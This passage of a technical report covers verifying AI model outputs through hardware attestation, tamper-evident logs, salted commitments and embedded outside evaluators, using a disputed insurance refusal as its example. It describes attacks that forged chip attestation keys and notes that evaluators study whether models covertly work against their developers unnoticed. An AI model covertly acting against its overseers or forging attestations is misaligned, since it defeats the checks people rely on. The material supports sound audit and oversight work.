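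Duddu and He's system also uses a second model to check each answer for private details and a third to rewrite any answer that fails the check. Each step gets its own signature. An insurer that filters its model's replies could use the same method to show whether the refusal was the model's original text or a rewrite.

Duddu and He tested this on one H100 with Intel TDX, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The program hashed the weights once, at startup, which took about a minute. Having the chip sign every record added between 0.02 and 0.18 per cent to the running time, while signing with the program's own key added at most 0.014 per cent. The long runs make these percentages look smaller, but in one application the chip's signatures and the hashing took only 6 to 11 milliseconds per party. For a refusal that took twelve seconds to produce, that would be less than 0.1 per cent. Duddu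 and He expect the design to work with larger models and several GPUs, but they haven't tested either.

The program can also collect many records in a Merkle tree and have the chip sign only the root. Each claimant then receives her own record and a short inclusion proof. If the program mixes a random number into each record before hashing it, she learns nothing about the other claims.

The three signatures don't cover the seed, the temperature or the number of runs, so the insurer could run the claim three times and keep the one refusal without the signatures revealing it. The program could number its runs, but the operator might restart it from an earlier state, so the program would also have to send the numbers to an outside log. Basing the seed on a value from the claimant would help too, as it does for replays.

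### A certificate for office computers

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a provenance certificate for models that run on personal computers and office workstations. The certificate relies on a *TPM*, a security component in most modern PCs. A TPM stores measurements of the software that the computer started with and can sign them together with other data. It does not run the model or seal off the model's memory.

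For each reply, the inference software prepares a record with seven items:

- the time
- a hash of the query
- a hash of the response
- a hash of the manifest, which identifies the model's weight files
- the device's identifier
- the number format of the weights
- the version of the inference software

The TPM signs this record along with its measurements, and the computer adds the certificate to a hash-chained log. An auditor, regulator or court then verifies it in five steps.

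1. Check that the TPM's own certificate leads back to the manufacturer's published root certificate.
2. Check the TPM's signature.
3. Compare the measurements with those of an approved system image.
4. Compare the manifest hash with the one that the model's developer publishes.
5. Hash the response in dispute and compare the result with the certificate.

None of these steps checks the query, although the certificate contains its hash. In the kitchen claim, the parties disagree about whether the claim file included the plumber's report, so the verifier would have to add a sixth step and hash the file.

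The third step matters most because a TPM will sign any record it receives, so a program that made up a refusal could get a valid signature for it. The measurements rule this out only if the approved system image contains no such program and prevents everyone, including the insurer's administrators, from adding one. The time in the record also comes from software on the insurer's computer, so it needs the same outside timestamp as any other log entry.

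Vinjam and Narukulla specify the certificate but report no working version or measurements, so their design is much less developed than the Trusted Model Environment.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024, mainly to protect privacy. When a request is too demanding for an Apple phone or computer, the device sends it to a service called Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it. Those servers must first attest to running software whose measurements appear in a public, append-only log, similar in purpose to the certificate logs described earlier. The device won't send data to any other server, so the user doesn't have to check anything.

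Apple promises to publish every software image within 90 days of logging it. Outsiders might therefore have to wait until June to examine the software that handled a request in March, but Apple could not swap in a different version in the meantime without detection. Researchers receive the compiled programs but only part of the source code, which makes their work harder. The servers have no remote access for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after replying.

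At first, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, so a user who wanted to check Apple's conduct had to trust Apple itself. In June 2026, Apple moved some of the work to Nvidia GPUs as part of a new version of its assistant Siri, as Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these machines are in Google's data centres and combine Nvidia's confidential mode, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple still controls the software, and it planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

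Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes Google's rule that a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". This check helps Google keep unapproved software off its own servers. An outsider would also need to know those values and which software they stand for. Apple keeps a public log to provide that information about its own service.

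Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by Ernst & Young, an outside auditor, on Apple's controls over server setup between May 2025 and April 2026. Apple notes that these examinations did not evaluate the performance or integrity of its AI services. The audit is therefore evidence about how Apple manages its servers, but not about any particular reply.

### Can a user keep a receipt for one reply?

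Users of Apple's Private Cloud Compute can switch on a report of the requests that their device has sent to the service, but Apple doesn't describe anything like the signed record that the kitchen claimant needs. On a Mac, the report covers the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, and the user can export it as a file. The Eclectic Light Company's *Check Writing Tools using AIR* (2024) found that the report's entries for model requests begin with the time, an identifier and details of the prompt template. Much of the rest may be encoded data that means little to a reader.

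The user's own device writes this file, and Apple doesn't mention any server signature that ties a request to its reply. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks what attestation can show where a particular request was processed. The question matters more now that the work is split between Apple's data centres and Google's. Apple keeps no copies of its own, so it could not use them to settle a later dispute either.

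A server can give receipts and still delete the data. It could sign the hashes of the request, the model and the reply, send the signature back with the reply, and then delete everything. The user would keep the text, and anyone she showed it to could check it against the hashes. Duddu and He's measurements suggest that this would add only milliseconds. In the kitchen dispute, however, the insurer is the user, so the claimant would benefit only if the insurer had to give her the receipt in March, along with the input it covers.

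### What the verifier has to trust

The whole chain depends on the chip maker's keys. Anyone who obtains a genuine attestation key can sign a report about software that never ran, and the verifier's checks will all succeed. The maker can revoke a key it knows to be stolen, but a key stolen without anyone noticing stays valid.

Chips also contain *firmware*, built-in software that can have bugs. Attestations normally identify the firmware version, so a verifier can reject versions with known faults. To check an old report, the verifier needs to find out which faults have since been discovered in the March version.

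Someone also has to read the program's source code, because a measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. If the program hashes the claim file and then drops the last page before passing it to the model, every signature will be valid but the record will be false. Ideally, independent experts read the source, compile it themselves and get the same measurement. They may still miss a mistake. Attestation would have certified replies affected by Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025 like any others, though it would have shown later which replies came from the faulty version.

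Duddu and He also leave *side channels* mostly out of scope. These are indirect clues, such as timing, from which an outsider can infer what happens inside a sealed environment. They did close one, in which generation time reveals the length of an answer, by having their program always generate a fixed number of tokens and remove the padding afterwards. A side channel that reveals part of a claim harms the claimant's privacy, but one that reveals a signing key lets an attacker forge signed statements, so statements signed with that key can no longer serve as evidence.

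### The attacks of 2025 and custody of the machine

In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each required physical access to the machine but only inexpensive equipment. Together, they broke protections in Intel's SGX and TDX and in AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered Intel attestation keys, which let the researchers forge reports that passed as genuine. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode, because that mode depends on the processor's attestation.

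Intel and AMD replied that these products were not designed to resist such physical attacks. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. Its document on the H100 had already excluded "Sophisticated Physical attacks", as noze points out.

The reply is reasonable for the usual customer of these products. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers, other tenants and a curious administrator, none of whom can easily get hours of unsupervised physical access to the machine. The cloud company has little reason to attack its own hardware and would lose a lot of business if anyone found out.

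The regulator in the kitchen dispute suspects the provider of running a cheaper model. If the provider owns the servers, it can remove one from the rack, so it is the party best placed to carry out the attacks that the chip makers exclude. Nobody would go to that trouble to refuse one claim for 9,000 euros, but a stolen key can sign any number of false reports until someone revokes it, so the provider could spread the cost of the attack over every request it serves. The office certificate has the same weakness if the insurer is the suspect, because the insurer owns the computer with the TPM.

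The same attestation is much stronger evidence when the person suspected of tampering has no physical access to the machine. If the claimant suspects that the insurer edited the refusal after receiving it, a signature from the provider's hardware should show whether it did, unless the insurer and the provider are working together.

The provider could therefore make its attestations more convincing by giving up custody of the chips. If it rented machines from an unrelated cloud company, it would need that company's help or a break-in to get physical access to them. An attestation doesn't normally show which building a chip is in, so the cloud company would also have to confirm which chips it holds. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its service, and a regulator could demand a similar list and reject attestations from chips that aren't on it.

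Apple's precautions for its own data centres offer a partial model for servers that stay with the provider. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server and arming a tamper switch. It inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. When the owner is the suspect, the observer is the most valuable precaution because the owner controls the others. The observer would also have to keep returning, since a provider can open a server long after it passed inspection.

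A regulator can also combine attestation with the random replays described earlier. Attestation would cover every reply with little overhead, and the replays would make forgery risky. If a provider forged its reports to hide its use of a cheaper model, its replies would still come from that model and would fail a replay against the approved weights.

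## Giving auditors access without exposing users or model weights

To replay the kitchen refusal, a regulator needs the claimant's documents, the insurer's system prompt and the provider's weights. The claim form contains her address and bank details, and the plumber's report names a third person. The insurer treats the prompt as a trade secret, partly because a claimant who knew its wording could tailor a claim to it. The provider guards its weights just as closely. Removing all of this from the record would protect everyone involved but leave the regulator with almost nothing to check.

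### Keeping contents apart from their hashes

An insurer can put only hashes in its log and keep the documents in a separate store, as in the example entry for the refusal. Auditors can then check the log for later changes without opening any claims.

However, a bare hash of a guessable value reveals the value, and this affects more than one-word answers such as "pay" or "refuse". If kitchen claims are always below 10,000 euros, there are only a million possible amounts in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. A refusal letter is also easy to guess if the insurer writes it from a template in which only a few words vary. The plumber's report is too long to guess, but anyone with a copy could hash it and discover that she had used it in a claim.

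The log should therefore contain commitments instead of bare hashes. Each commitment uses a secret random number, called a *salt* here, which the insurer keeps with the documents, not in the log. Each field needs its own salt, because showing an auditor one field would otherwise reveal the salt that protects the others.

The system prompt is a sensible exception, because a new salt for every claim would hide whether two claimants faced the same instructions. If the insurer uses one salt for each version of the prompt, claims with the same version have the same prompt hash, and the wording stays hidden.

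### Showing part of an entry

The fields of one entry can form a small Merkle tree, whose root goes into the main log. Each leaf is

hᵢ = H(saltᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ)

Including the field's name prevents the insurer from presenting the upload time as the time of the decision. The example below shows the March entry, reduced to eight fields, as a regulator might receive it if it wanted to know only the run's start time and which model ran. The hashes are invented.

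```
entry root: 9d4e...

1  run_started     2026-03-09T10:14:07Z            salt 1f8c...
2  model           example-large-2026-01, a44c...  salt 77b0...
3  sampling        withheld
4  system_prompt   withheld      h34   = 3ac9...
5  claim_form      withheld
6  plumber_report  withheld
7  request_sent    withheld
8  output          withheld      h5678 = e210...
```

The regulator checks it as follows.

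1. It hashes fields 1 and 2 with their salts and combines the results to get h12.
2. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
3. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the entry's root.
4. It uses an inclusion proof to confirm that this root was in the log in March.

The claimant would instead receive fields 5, 6 and 8 with their salts, plus the hashes h7 and h1234, and could compute the same root from them. She can then confirm that the entry contains her plumber's report and that the output matches her letter, without seeing the system prompt. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital identity documents, uses salted hashes in a similar way to let people prove their age without showing their address.

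An insurer that chooses which fields to withhold can hide its own errors. If field 6 contained "none" because the software had dropped the report, the insurer might call the field confidential. The regulator should therefore decide in advance who may see which fields. Every entry should also list the same fields, including empty ones. Even then, a neighbour who knows when the pipe burst might recognise the claim from its time alone.

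### Deleting by destroying a key

Companies copy their files to backups, which makes deletion difficult. They can encrypt the documents and salts using a separate 32-byte key for each claim, then destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable at once. The log's inclusion and consistency proofs still work because they use only the hashes.

Destroying the key doesn't work if a copy of it survives or someone has kept a decrypted file, and nobody can prove that neither exists. An insurer could also destroy the key to an awkward claim and say it was protecting the claimant's privacy. The insurer should therefore log each deletion with the date, the reason and the person who approved it, and suspend deletion for any claim in dispute.

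### Is the leftover hash personal data?

The log still contains 9d4e... after the deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping data that identify people for longer than necessary, and Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. Both rules can allow a company to keep data during an ongoing dispute, and Article 17 makes exceptions for data needed for legal claims or to meet a legal duty. The difficulty arises years later, when the insurer no longer has a reason to keep her file.

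The argument that the hash is still personal data draws on guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data-protection authorities. In guidelines on blockchains issued for consultation in April 2025, the board generally treats hashed personal data as personal data and rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying. In its January 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation, the board also says that deleting the information that links data to a person does not automatically make the data anonymous, because the data must still meet the ordinary test for anonymity. The example entry in the earlier section would probably fail that test, because its name contains a claim number.

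The opposing argument is that the hash stops being personal data once the salt is deleted. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data are personal only if someone could identify the person by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Without the salt, even the insurer can't check a guess against the hash, which is then no more informative than a random number. Under the blockchain guidelines, data left on the chain can also become anonymous if the company erases the data elsewhere that made identification possible. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot trace them back to people.

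A salted hash is therefore probably no longer personal data if the insurer has destroyed the salt and the log has no claim number beside the hash. An unsalted hash of a guessable fact is probably still personal data. The claimant could still recognise her own entry if she kept the salt as part of a receipt. That seems a weak reason to treat the salted hash as personal data when the insurer holds it, but an authority might disagree.

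If an authority ordered the insurer to remove the hash, other customers would suffer, because the inclusion proofs of neighbouring entries depend on it. The insurer can reduce this problem by starting a new tree each month and deleting each tree once nobody can bring a claim about that month.

### The ChatGPT log dispute

In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them. Users' conversations with ChatGPT contained evidence of what it reproduced. OpenAI's policy was to erase a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it.

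On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The *Times* and other news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI called this speculation and objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

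The parties then fought over a sample of conversations. The news organisations had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

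The news organisations replied that they also needed the ordinary conversations, which would show how people used ChatGPT and could help rebut OpenAI's accusation that the *Times* had manipulated ChatGPT into producing the examples in its complaint. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. Judge Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges accepted that conversations without news articles could matter to OpenAI's fair-use defence. They considered users' privacy adequately protected by the removal of identifying details, the court's limits on who could see the data, and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million.

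Both sides had reasonable concerns. If OpenAI's percentage was right, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were directly relevant, and the rest belonged to people with no part in the lawsuit. Removing names and account details does not always hide who these people are, because someone who pastes in a letter about her flooded kitchen may be recognisable from the story. But if OpenAI had designed the search, the defendant would have decided what counted as evidence, and the search might have missed articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

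The case also shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete data. Encrypting each conversation with its own key would not have helped OpenAI, because the court could have ordered it to keep the keys. OpenAI had to save so much because nobody knew which conversations mattered. An insurer usually knows which refusal is in dispute, so it can save that claim's key and keep deleting the others on schedule. This works only if the complaint arrives before the key is due to be deleted.

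### Letting someone else choose the evidence

When a regulator asks an insurer for logs, as the AI Act will allow, the insurer normally finds the entries and sends them. This works well when the regulator can name a claim, but less well for a request such as "typical refusals from March", because the insurer can pick favorable ones.

A random draw removes that choice. The insurer first publishes the log's root and the number of entries, n. A public source then issues a random number R that nobody could have predicted, and the auditor inspects entries

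kᵢ = 1 + (H(R, i) mod n)

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so neither the insurer nor a friendly auditor can steer the draw. The spot-check formula gives the number of entries needed. To cover unlogged runs, the auditor should also draw some cases from an outside list, such as the provider's invoices or complaints to the regulator.

Each sampled entry still exposes someone's claim to the auditor. Most checks need only a few fields, so the auditor can start with redacted entries and ask for the full text only where something looks wrong.

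### A sealed environment for code and weights

Auditors also need to keep their test cases secret, because a certificate is worth little if the company knew the tests beforehand. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) aim to protect both sides' secrets in *Attestable Audits*, using the trusted hardware described in the previous section.

1. The company and the auditor each check an attestation that a sealed environment is running the program they agreed on.
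2. The company sends in its weights and the auditor sends in its tests, both encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
3. The environment runs the tests and releases the result, with a signed statement containing hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data.
4. A customer can later compare the hash of the weights in that statement with the one in an attestation from the live service.

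Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran common safety tests on Llama 3.1. They aimed to certify a model, but the same setup could check individual records. The auditor's program could load 300 random entries from the insurer's log, replay them with the approved weights, and report how many matched, without revealing the claims or the weights to anyone outside.

The company would still worry that the auditor's program might leak confidential data. Limiting the output is an effective defence. A list of 300 yes-or-no answers contains at most 300 bits, while a model of 140 gigabytes contains about 1.1 trillion. Free-form answers are much riskier. Duddu and He warn that a model in a sealed environment can still reveal private inputs in its replies, especially to someone who asks adversarial questions. They therefore filter the model's output and train it to resist such questions. But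 if a reply is paraphrased to protect privacy, the auditor no longer sees the exact text in dispute.

When someone searches a private collection in their design, the model reads every record in turn, so the server's operator can't tell from the pattern of access which records were relevant. A regulator could therefore look for refusals that ignored a tradesman's report without the insurer learning which ones the regulator had found.

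Researchers discussed such arrangements in May 2026 at a FAR.AI and Center for AI Safety workshop on verifying AI development. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented audit methods that keep the developer's model and the auditor's tests private from each other. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current sealed environments are typically impractical for large-scale use of the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The workshop also covered sensors that measure a data centre's power use. Their readings reveal little about anyone's text or weights, which might make them acceptable to rival countries, but they are much too coarse to help an auditor check a single refusal.

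### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, two leading AI companies have tried a less technical solution, letting outside evaluators work on their premises and see nonpublic material. These evaluators study models and safeguards rather than settle customers' disputes, but their contracts raise the same problem of how an outsider can report on confidential evidence.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company said it did this because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, some of which is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But the company can require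 them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The terms below come from the evaluators' announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's description of the programme.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can publish |
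|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report under its own editorial control, with possible redactions and no results about internal-only models |
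| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management, will receive the complete findings, including those the public can't see. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

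Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

#### What happened when the evaluators began to report

METR tested the arrangement at Anthropic for its report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It published its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

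A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the missing information, which she said could help other developers speed up (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Salted hashes could reduce that difficulty without revealing the redacted passages. If METR published a salted hash of each passage, a court that later obtained the passages could confirm that they were the ones METR had relied on. Until then, readers would still have to trust METR's judgment, which is easier if they know whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, included a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

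Restricting what evaluators can see is a more serious problem, because they can't assess evidence they never receive. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

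In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research institute GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators get the same access as company staff who do similar work, under terms agreed beforehand. They also call for detailed reports at least every quarter. An agreement for checking individual outputs would also need to specify that the evaluator, not the company, draws the sample.

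### Who should hold the keys

An auditor who collects evidence also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed address in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Keeping evidence on the audited company's premises avoids creating another copy, but lets the company withhold it.

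*Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, prevents any one organisation from controlling the key. Suppose the key to the kitchen claim is 7. The software picks a random number, say 4, and calculates 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The insurer gets 11, the regulator 15 and an independent trustee 19. Any two of them can work out the line through their points and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. Real systems do this modulo a large prime, so that nobody can learn anything about the key from one share.

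The insurer and the trustee could open claims for routine audits, and the regulator and the trustee could open them if the insurer refused. Deleting a claim would require at least two of the three to destroy their shares of the key, so the insurer could not do it alone. Splitting the key does not protect the claimant from her insurer, which has to read the claim to decide it and could secretly keep a copy of the documents. The regulator and the trustee could also read claims without good reason, so each opening should create an entry in a log that the insurer can see.

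The insurer should not control the key that signs the log's roots either, so an outside log operator should hold it. If the auditor draws an entry that the insurer cannot open, the auditor should count it as a failed check, like a missing proof. The only exception is an entry whose deletion was properly approved and logged before the draw.
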